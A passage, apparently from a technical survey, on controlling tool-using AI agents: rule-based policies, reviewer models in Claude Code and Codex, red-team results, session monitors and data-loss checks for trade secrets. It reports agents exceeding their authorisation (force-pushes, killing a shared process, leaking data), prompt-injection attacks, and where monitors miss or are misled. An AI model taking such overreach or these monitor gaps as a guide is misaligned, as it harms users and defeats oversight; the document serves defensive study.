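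Sapien relies on a model to write a correct policy minutes before anyone needs it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, move most of that work to before deployment. A model drafts general rules from tool specifications, ordinary tasks and past attacks, and people review them. The finished policy has three layers:

- Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs.
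- Hard invariants apply to every task. One example is a ban on sending data out because of instructions in untrusted content.
- Procedural obligations set conditions for doubtful cases, for instance when the target of an action is uncertain.

When the agent proposes a tool call, ActGov describes it with a fixed set of features, each with a short list of possible values. Ordinary code can set many of these features, such as whether the tool sends data out. A language model sets those that depend on understanding text, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an outside document. The rules alone then determine the verdict from the features.

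Because the features have a limited number of values, a program can check the rules exhaustively before deployment. ActGov uses Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. For each security requirement, it looks for a counterexample:

```
exists features r and verdict v such that
  r is possible  AND  the policy gives r the verdict v
  AND  v violates the requirement for r
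```

If the solver finds a counterexample, the designers revise the rules, and they deploy the policy only when none exists. The check proves that the rules meet the stated requirements for every combination of features, but not that the features describe the call correctly. If the model labels an attacker's account number as coming from the user, the rules will produce the wrong verdict.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. They used half of the attack cases to develop the rules and the other half to test them. GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds. Unlike in the Sapien evaluation, they ran real attacks against working agents.

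| Benchmark | Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, ActGov | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% | 0.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| AgentDyn | MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% | 0.4% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| AgentDyn | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% | 0.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o mini | 11.1% | 0.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
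| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% | 0% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| AgentDojo | MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% | 0% | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% | 0% | 87.8% | 75.5% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 3.6% | 0% | 65.3% | 61.2% |

The completion rates are for tasks without an attack. ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but in half of the rows it also lowered the completion rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. Its attack figures look better than Sapien's mainly because the tests differ. At least 89% of the attacks in ActGov's tests failed even with no defence, since the models mostly ignored them, whereas the Sapien evaluation gave no credit for a model's own resistance.

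The rules also worked poorly on benchmarks they weren't developed on. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks under rules developed on AgentDojo, and 22% of AgentDojo's tasks under rules developed on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, but a company that gave its agent new tools without revising the rules could end up with an agent that resists attacks but fails at most of its tasks.

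### Rules over sequences

Sapien's payment policy depends on the order of calls because the agent has to read the invoice before paying it. Order also matters when two calls are harmless separately but not together. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, work through a case with two legitimate tools, one that queries a database and one that updates a project on GitHub. The task permits both the query and the update. But if the agent reads database records and then updates the project, the records may end up on an outside service. ToolGuardian catches this with a rule about the pair:

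```
block the workflow if
  one call reads sensitive data
  AND a later call updates an outside service
  AND no exception permits that transfer
```

In a test of 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps, ToolGuardian made the right decision every time. Ravindran and Deochake also wrote the policy as ordinary program code, which did equally well. When they removed the rules about combinations from that version, it got 16 right, and all four errors were misses in scenarios with several steps. They caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, not that they would cover real workflows.

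The rule depends only on the order of the calls. It would block a "tests passed" update if the agent had read customer records beforehand, even though the update contained none of them. Distinguishing this update from one that does contain customer records requires tracking the data itself, for example with labels.

### What a monitor can enforce

This imprecision has a theoretical explanation. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied a monitor that watches a program's steps and has one power, to halt the program when its next step would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, policies which require that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a policy has to meet three conditions:

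- Each run of the program either obeys or breaks the policy by itself, whatever the program might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

These conditions apply because the monitor observes only one run, can't observe future events, and has to act at a definite moment.

A ban on sending messages after reading a file meets all three conditions. Schneider represents it as a machine with two states. The machine starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send. ToolGuardian's rule has the same structure, with exceptions added.

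The monitor can't precisely enforce a ban on leaking information, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, which the monitor can't observe. It can enforce a stricter policy that prevents leaks, such as no sending after reading, but that also stops harmless messages.

Obligations are also hard to enforce. If the policy says that every customer who reports a fault must eventually get an answer, the monitor can never declare a violation, because an answer could still come. A one-hour deadline turns this into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

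When most agent harnesses block a call, they return a refusal and let the agent continue instead of halting it. Schneider considered this variation and concluded that it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can change what a program does can enforce more policies than one that can only stop it. The paper's edit automaton can suppress a step that the program attempts or insert steps on its behalf. It must be sound, so that everything that takes effect obeys the policy, and transparent, so that a run that already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. For agents, soundness means no misses and transparency means no false blocks. Edit automata can meet both requirements for some policies that aren't safety properties, including some obligations.

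For example, a company might require every refund to have a matching entry in its accounts. If an agent proposes the refund first, a halting monitor must immediately either allow it, though the entry may never follow, or halt the agent and perhaps prevent a proper pair of actions. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent proposes the entry, then release both. Holding back a call is harder with an AI agent than with an ordinary program, because the harness normally gives the model the result of one call before asking for the next. The substitute actions in AgentSpec are a simple form of insertion.

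### Incomplete rules and broad rules

All these results assume that the rules describe the right actions, and the main objection to rules is that they often don't. Schneider noted that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, and some of these may be hard to find. An agent with a command line can send messages in a great many ways.

Rules written by a model can also be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of their risky coding cases as examples and had it write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87% of the rest. Some misses came from rules that fitted the examples too closely. One rule, meant to protect critical configuration files, covered only the files named in the examples. In a test with a household robot, o1 wrote a rule that was too broad. Told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, it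 banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

People who write their own rules tend to make them too broad, perhaps because narrow rules mean more interruptions. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python. Allowing an interpreter permits almost anything in practice, because it runs whatever program the agent gives it. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly all the rule-writers had given the agent such freedom if the shares are of all users, and about half had if they are of rule-writers only. Anthropic published the figures to argue for auto mode, but they are counts of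 users' settings and leave less room for interpretation than a survey would.

One response is to generate narrower policies for each task. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The model that wrote the simple tool list left out the email tool, because an agent with that tool could send anything to anyone. The task failed because one item required a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the to-do list and then allowed email only to the sender, so the agent could reply without being able to email anyone else.

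But a generated policy can only be as specific as the request. If a user says "handle my inbox", Sapien permits a wide range of actions. Sapien also works best with tools that do one thing. A rule can check the recipient and amount when a tool sends money, but a tool for running Python takes only a program, whose effects may be hard to predict. Tiffany and colleagues switched off the Python tool for every agent in their Toolathlon tests, so their results don't cover the kind of permission that so many Claude Code users had granted.

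The other approach is to ignore the broadest rules. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any allow rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrower rules still apply before a call reaches the reviewer model. The settings file doesn't change, and the ignored rules take effect again if the user leaves auto mode. Administrators can also add prohibitions that a user's request doesn't override. Ignoring the broadest rules closes the largest gap in users' own rules, but Anthropic leaves it to the reviewer model to decide whether a particular Python program is within the scope of the task.

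## Using a second model to judge whether an action was authorised

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a reviewer model that reads the user's request alongside the proposed tool call. The command's text alone isn't enough to judge whether an action was authorised, because the same command may be authorised by one request but not another. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", for example, it's unclear which branches count as old. Blocking every deletion on the shared server would sometimes stop the agent from doing what the user wanted, but allowing them all would sometimes destroy a colleague's work.

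### Why rules can't read intent

Many users write their limits in prose. Claude Code, for example, reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions in such files with the permission rules that the software can enforce. "Never commit secrets" has no matching rule, because permission rules don't inspect what a file contains. An automated classifier found a matching rule for only 16.6% of the instructions, and a check by two human annotators suggested that even this was too high. For instructions about authorisation or approval, the classifier's estimate was 6.9%.

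Agents go out of scope more often when nobody states the limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code two versions of the same harmless tasks, one with a statement of what the agent was authorised to do and one without. The agent went out of scope in 17.1% of the tasks without the statement and in none of the tasks with it. Other agents and models also did worse without the statement. The study included only scenarios that could reveal a difference, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

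An agent can misread even a plainly worded message. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an AI model play the user from there. In one scenario, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 treated the questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. Across all scenarios, the overreach was usually mild. The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score, 1. A reviewer model therefore has to find a few serious actions among many acceptable ones.

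### How auto mode reviews an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a tool call can pass through three tiers. Anthropic arranged them so that routine work wouldn't have to wait for a model:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run at once. So does any call that one of the user's narrow allow rules covers.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
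3. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer in the current version also checks edits to a few protected locations, such as Claude Code's own configuration, even when they are inside the project.

The reviewer's instructions explain how to work out what an action will do and how to interpret the user's authorisation. Customers can change the list of trusted places, the actions to block and the exceptions. The reviewer compares the action with the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's request. It has to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording, so if an agent writes and runs a Python program, the reviewer evaluates the program itself.

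The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the model flags a call, it reads the same material again with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. This second pass takes less computation than a fresh review because the system can reuse most of the processing from the first. The second stage reviews only flagged calls, so it can reverse false blocks but can't catch unauthorised calls that the first stage let through.

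The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, for example, might mislead the reviewer. It also removes the results of tool calls, since injected instructions usually arrive in them. When its engineers left both in, the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions. They suspect a shorter transcript is easier to read. When they removed the user's messages too, the reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

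This design prevents the reviewer from checking some facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that ID in a search or guessed it. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information by having the harness collect it. Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before a command that would discard unsaved work, and gives the reviewer the result. The reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md. When it still lacks the facts, it may block the action by default. For example, it may block a recursive deletion whose target depends on output it never received.

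### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured both stages when it introduced auto mode.

| Test set | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for out-of-scope behaviour and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

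Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that made 100 such calls during a long task would have about a one in three chance of at least one false block if errors were independent. Real errors cluster around particular commands, so some users will see many false blocks and others none. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, have included a block since mid-May 2026, though the figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

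### Reading too much into consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a branch's history on the server), but then treated something the user had said as permission. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting anything. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that one approval as permission for later actions too. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

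Judging whether an action was authorised is hard because people don't list every step when they ask for something. A reviewer model that required the user to name each step would block most ordinary work. If it accepted any step that served the user's goal, it would never catch an overeager agent, because that agent's actions do serve the goal.

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user can currently clear most blocks only by directly describing the exact action the agent is about to take. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The reviewer still has to decide whether requests between these extremes are specific enough.

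Users can also limit their consent during a conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewing model blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. However, the limit exists only in the transcript, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long transcript to save space.

When an agent gives part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that works under its direction, the instructions appear where a user's message would normally be. Anything the first agent asks for therefore looks authorised, even if the user never approved it. To catch this, auto mode also reviews the delegated task before the subagent starts, while the task can still be compared with the user's own words.

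Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their 128 prompts described infrastructure work in which the user's aim was clear but the extent of the target, the possible damage or the risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer never received.

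Even among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocked about 30% of each group, so a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had authorised the action. These rates don't predict performance in everyday use, where most requests are less ambiguous, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April. But they fit the pattern Anthropic found in its own misses. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that risky actions might pass when the user's intent was ambiguous.

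### Codex Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI added a feature called Auto-review to Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how it works. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask for approval to do anything else. Previously a person answered each request, unless the user had switched the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers instead.

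The boundary of the sandbox therefore determines what gets reviewed. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product documentation, lists the main triggers:

- a command that needs more access than the sandbox gives
- a network request that the sandbox blocks
- an edit to a file outside the permitted folders
- a call to an outside tool whose settings require approval
- a visit to a new website through the agent's browser

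Anything the sandbox allows runs without review, so the choice of sandbox is as important as the reviewer. If an organisation puts valuable files in the folder where the agent may write, Auto-review won't check what the agent does to them.

The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. In OpenAI's internal use, it approves low-risk actions and requires sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk ones.

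Auto-review gives its reviewer more information than auto mode does. The reviewer receives the agent's visible progress messages and the results of tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally look things up without changing anything. It might therefore be able to confirm that job abc123 belongs to the user. However, this also exposes the reviewer to text from the agent and from outside sources, which Anthropic chose to avoid. Anthropic's comparison favoured leaving that text out, but it tested one model on Anthropic's own cases and doesn't show that the same choice would suit Codex.

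OpenAI published these results in April 2026:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, from internal use | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 99.3% denied |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a benchmark for agent monitors | 96.1% had at least one action denied |

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Without the reviewer, users would have been interrupted 720 times.

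The 99.1% measures convenience rather than accuracy, because users had already approved the requests in that sample, and users approve nearly everything. The remaining 0.9% may include dangerous requests that users accepted without much thought, as well as false blocks. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues often agreed with the reviewer's assessment that the missed cases weren't serious.

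OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, so it missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for auto mode. These figures can't be used to rank the two products, because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. Anthropic's own results differ by a factor of three between real overeager actions and synthetic leaks. OpenAI's reviewer at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising both risk and intent. OpenAI's documentation still refers readers to the April post for its evaluation results.

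### Later tests

Anthropic's newer figures come from tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find where auto mode failed. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository was public and where each kind of data could be sent. Apollo then tested the revised reviewer on attacks Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

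Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the improvements, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the changes generalise. Anthropic gives no corresponding figure for false blocks, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from better judgment rather than a stricter reviewer. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

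Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes design questions that the exercise raised, including what it means for a user to authorise an action when the task runs for hours or days. Asking the user at every doubtful step would defeat the purpose of leaving the agent to work, but a general instruction at the start can't count as informed consent to a step that nobody foresaw.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run a comparison with Codex. The testers used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to the user, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

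| Agent | Successful attacks with the reviewer | Successful attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0% with each of three Claude models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column shows that most of the difference comes from the models. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even with no reviewer, so auto mode had very little left to prevent. Auto-review faced more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped roughly two-thirds of them. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which reviewer is better, and none about overeager actions, because it covered only prompt injection.

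The test also left out protections in the companies' own browser products, because the testers used their own software to connect both agents to a browser. They tested the versions available on July 17th 2026. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change the results. The developer Simon Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, called Anthropic's conclusions "big claims".

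The most relevant new evidence on overeager actions in real use is Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those in which a person approved each action. These are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, not of all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

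In a separate study, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. The study helped persuade Anthropic to make auto mode the default for many customers in August. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The reviewer now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the March figures came from Sonnet 4.6.

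### One action or a whole session

A reviewer that must decide before each call runs focuses on the next action, but some harm becomes visible only over several actions. An agent might change a deployment script so that it would send out a password, save the change, and publish it an hour later. Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when the agent introduces such a change or only when something executes or publishes it. Blocking early may stop work that would never have caused harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. Auto mode now blocks such a change when the agent commits or pushes it, even if the script has not run yet.

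Auto mode's reviewer receives earlier tool calls, so it can take the history into account. It also reviews a subagent's complete record of actions when the subagent finishes, but by then the actions have happened, so the review can only attach a warning to the results.

Snowflake, a cloud data company, built a detector that judges whole sessions. The system first removes access keys and user identities from the session records. A small, inexpensive model then reads each record and discards it if it looks harmless. A more capable model examines the rest with additional context, such as the person's role and what they were authorised to do. Both models return a decision with a short explanation, supporting evidence and a confidence score, which a security administrator can use to investigate.

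In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from employees whose job was to test systems by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took their authorised testing into account. This context could make it miss a real violation, since an agent that went beyond an approved test might look much like one that stayed within it. Snowflake doesn't report planting any such violations, so the trial shows that the detector can avoid false alarms but not that it would notice an agent going too far.

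A second trial covered about 12,000 agent sessions from ordinary engineering staff and flagged three people. In one case, an agent had gone out of scope and terminated a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a network scan. Three other models reviewed every session as a check, and humans examined the cases where the models disagreed. Snowflake gives no miss rate from this review.

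The detector now processes about 18,000 of Snowflake's internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. A security team could plausibly read that many, but an alert may come too late. In the one confirmed case, the agent had already terminated the process.

OpenAI also combines the two approaches. In September 2026 it extended its asynchronous misalignment monitor to all outside customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, whereas this monitor can also flag an agent's actions inside it.

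### Predictability and flexibility

Unlike a fixed rule, a reviewer model may not give the same answer every time, and its owner can't read in advance how it will decide. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect this class of system ever to provide firm guarantees. Attackers and agents themselves can sometimes mislead a reviewer model into approving an action the user never authorised.

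The reviewer's behaviour can also change when the user has changed nothing. In March, auto mode's default instructions blocked direct pushes to `main`. They now allow pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, except branches whose names suggest that pushing would publish or deploy something. The new default is more convenient, and the reviewer still checks the content of the push, but a team that relied on the earlier block would have lost it through an ordinary update. Anthropic can also change the reviewer's model from its own servers.

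The reviewer's flexibility matters most where the right answer depends on the request. Most of the instructions in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* have no equivalent among the built-in rules, so replacing the reviewer with fixed rules would mean dropping those limits or holding many more calls for a person to review. For the few actions that must never happen, a fixed rule is better. Anthropic recommends one for this purpose because neither the reviewer nor the user's request can override it. An organisation's written instructions to the reviewer are weaker because a developer can add a personal exception that overrides some of them.

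A sandbox and a reviewer model work best together when the reviewer handles only the calls that need judgment. OpenAI advises customers who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding one folder the agent regularly uses or allowing the exact command that runs a project's tests. It warns against allowing every command that starts with `python`.

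## Detecting a reach for sensitive intellectual property

Some material needs protection whatever the agent's task is. For a software company this is mainly source code. Other examples are an AI developer's model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), a manufacturer's designs, unpublished research and other trade secrets, such as a production process. A reviewer model catches many attempts to send such material out, though Anthropic's missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data in March. Auto mode's reviewer also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so it may have to judge a transfer without seeing what is in the file. Other methods examine the material itself, its history or its destination.

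### What the law protects

US and EU law protect a trade secret only if its holder tries to keep it secret. The US definition, *18 U.S.C. §1839* (2021), requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to do so, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it. The definition covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including designs, programs and codes. It doesn't mention model weights, but it is broad enough that they could qualify.

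The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets similar conditions and requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, it doesn't list those steps, and a company that can't show it took any may lose its trade secret protection. A check on agents can therefore serve as legal evidence as well as a safeguard. According to an article in the National Law Review, courts will probably give most credit to technical measures such as blocking uploads of sensitive data to unapproved platforms and logging the use of AI tools.

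Giving a secret to an AI provider can also end its trade secret protection. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (January 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken frameworks she developed with ChatGPT. The court held that the frameworks weren't trade secrets, because she had shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. Her argument that she owned ChatGPT's output made no difference.

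She had used a consumer service. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026) argues that the same information may stay protected if a contract bars the provider from training on it and requires the provider to keep it confidential. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) says it is still unclear whether such a contract is enough on its own, and predicts that courts will also consider who had access and what the company's internal policies were.

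### Reading and sending

These contracts matter because an agent can disclose a file by reading it. The harness adds the file's contents to the next prompt, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, that prompt takes the contents outside the company. A check that blocks only outgoing files and messages doesn't prevent this. The material also stays in the agent's context, where it may influence anything the agent writes later.

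Blocking the read avoids both problems, but an agent can't fix code that it can't read. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) wanted a compromise that would let the compiler read sensitive files while keeping the agent from reading them. Roy's agent works on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain models of materials and chemical reactions that a research group hasn't published or has licensed on condition of secrecy. The compiler has to open those files to turn the source code into a runnable program. The agent needs the compiler's error messages to correct its edits, but it doesn't need the files themselves.

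None of the controls available to Roy could enforce this rule. The container, the permission rules and the sandbox can restrict a user account, a file path or the text of a command, but they can't restrict access based on which program is reading a file or why. Roy identified 15 ways the contents could reach the agent, including five that neither the permission rules nor the sandbox covered. Roy tried only two of the 15, so these findings rest mostly on an analysis of the configuration.

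The rules gave only partial protection, yet they still interrupted ordinary work, blocking 64 tool calls over seven weeks. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands together and only one named something protected, but the harness blocked the whole chain.

Roy's alternative is a trusted broker. A separate user account holds the protected files, runs the build and returns a filtered result. But compiler errors often quote the line that caused them, so a useful reply may reveal some of the protected code. If the broker returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can't use the errors to correct its work. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. It doesn't help when the protected code itself needs fixing.

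Most checks on a coding agent therefore have to happen when it sends something. *Tales from the Runtime Layer* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog post from the security vendor Onyx, argues that alerts about access to sensitive data become noise when reading that data is the agent's job. An access key in a local file is normal, but the same key in a request to an outside server probably isn't. The post's cases combine several customers' experiences, so they illustrate the argument but don't measure how well Onyx's product works. Blocking reads still makes sense for material outside the task. For example, an agent that maintains a company's website doesn't need to open the company's model weights.

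### Labels, matches and fingerprints

Companies use data loss prevention (DLP) software to stop employees from sending out confidential files, and the same methods can check an agent's tool calls.

The simplest detection method is a sensitivity label. A person or a classifier assigns a document a label such as "confidential", and the software stores it with the file. When a tool call would send the file, the check reads the label and applies the rule for that level. This fails if nobody labelled the file. It also fails if the agent copies the text into a new message, because the label usually stays with the original. Source code is plain text with no standard place for a label, so a company normally has to label the whole repository.

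Pattern matching searches outgoing text for a known format. It works well for access keys, many of which start with the same few characters, but not for chip designs or algorithms, which have no standard format. It also causes false blocks when harmless text, such as a dummy key in a test file, looks like a secret.

Exact-data matching looks for particular values instead of a general format. The company supplies a list, perhaps of customer account numbers or unreleased part numbers, and the software converts each entry into a hash, a short code computed from the text. It hashes the values in outgoing messages the same way and looks for matches. A random number is unlikely to trigger a match, but the software misses any value that isn't on the list.

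Document fingerprinting recognises a whole document by its text. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes a process in which an administrator uploads a template of 256 to 204,800 characters, such as a company's standard form for patent applications. The software computes a fingerprint from the template, compares outgoing documents with it, and treats a full or partial match as a hit. Microsoft warns that even saving a document in a newer file format can prevent a full match. Its older *Document Fingerprinting* page adds that the method misses password-protected files, image-only files, and documents that lack some of the template's text.

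A fingerprint made from a blank patent form can help catch a completed application before the company files it. But it matches only the form's text, so it will miss an email into which the agent has pasted only the paragraph that explains the invention.

### Decoys and volume limits

A decoy is a fake file or credential that looks valuable but has no use in any real task. The data owner places it among the real files and sets an alarm for any attempt to open or use it. The alarm can go off while the agent is still looking through files, before it has sent anything.

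Decoys work best against an agent that explores files outside its task, since one that goes straight to the real file never touches a decoy. Coding agents also search entire folders as part of normal work, so they may open a decoy by accident and cause a false alarm. A fake credential causes fewer false alarms, because a search may find it but only an attempt to use it sets off the alarm. Decoys can also test other defences. Roy used a folder of decoy files to confirm that the permission rules refused two kinds of read, since a failed test on the real files would have disclosed them.

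A volume limit counts the files or bytes that an agent reads or sends in a given period, and blocks or holds further calls once the count passes a threshold. It suits model weights because they are large. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, an agent would need 200 days to send it.

The same limit doesn't protect a formula that fits in one sentence. It may also block legitimate work, such as a full backup or the first download of a large repository. The limit must apply to the combined total for all of a company's agents, or several agents could exceed it together while each stays below it.

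### Why rewriting defeats matching

Agents routinely summarise, translate and rephrase what they read, which removes the text that matching software looks for. A common way to detect partial copies is to hash every run of a few consecutive words and count how many runs two documents share. Suppose a secret process document contains this sentence:

```
Heat the alloy to 940 degrees for six minutes before quenching it.
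```

It has ten runs of three words, starting with "heat the alloy" and "the alloy to". An agent might summarise it like this:

```
The metal needs six minutes at 940 °C and then a quench.
```

The summary reveals the whole process but contains none of the ten runs. An exact-data match on "940" would find the summary, but also many harmless documents. A translation into French would change nearly every word.

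*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems. Information can affect which tool an agent calls without appearing in the call, and it can pass through the agent's long-term memory. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in one session and writes it into a report three days later. By then, a tool that tracks data only within a session can no longer trace the forecast to its source.

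Their system, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these connections from the agent's log. It compares texts by meaning as well as wording, and records where stored memories came from. If it finds no shared content, it replaces the suspected source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the connections, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. The scenarios represent the three kinds of flow they designed it to find, so it may do less well elsewhere. Because NeuroTaint works only on a finished log, it can alert the owner that a secret got out but can't block the call.

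### Carrying the label with the data

Information-flow tracking doesn't need to recognise rewritten text, because it treats anything derived from a secret as secret, whatever the wording. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using labels that list who may read each piece of data.

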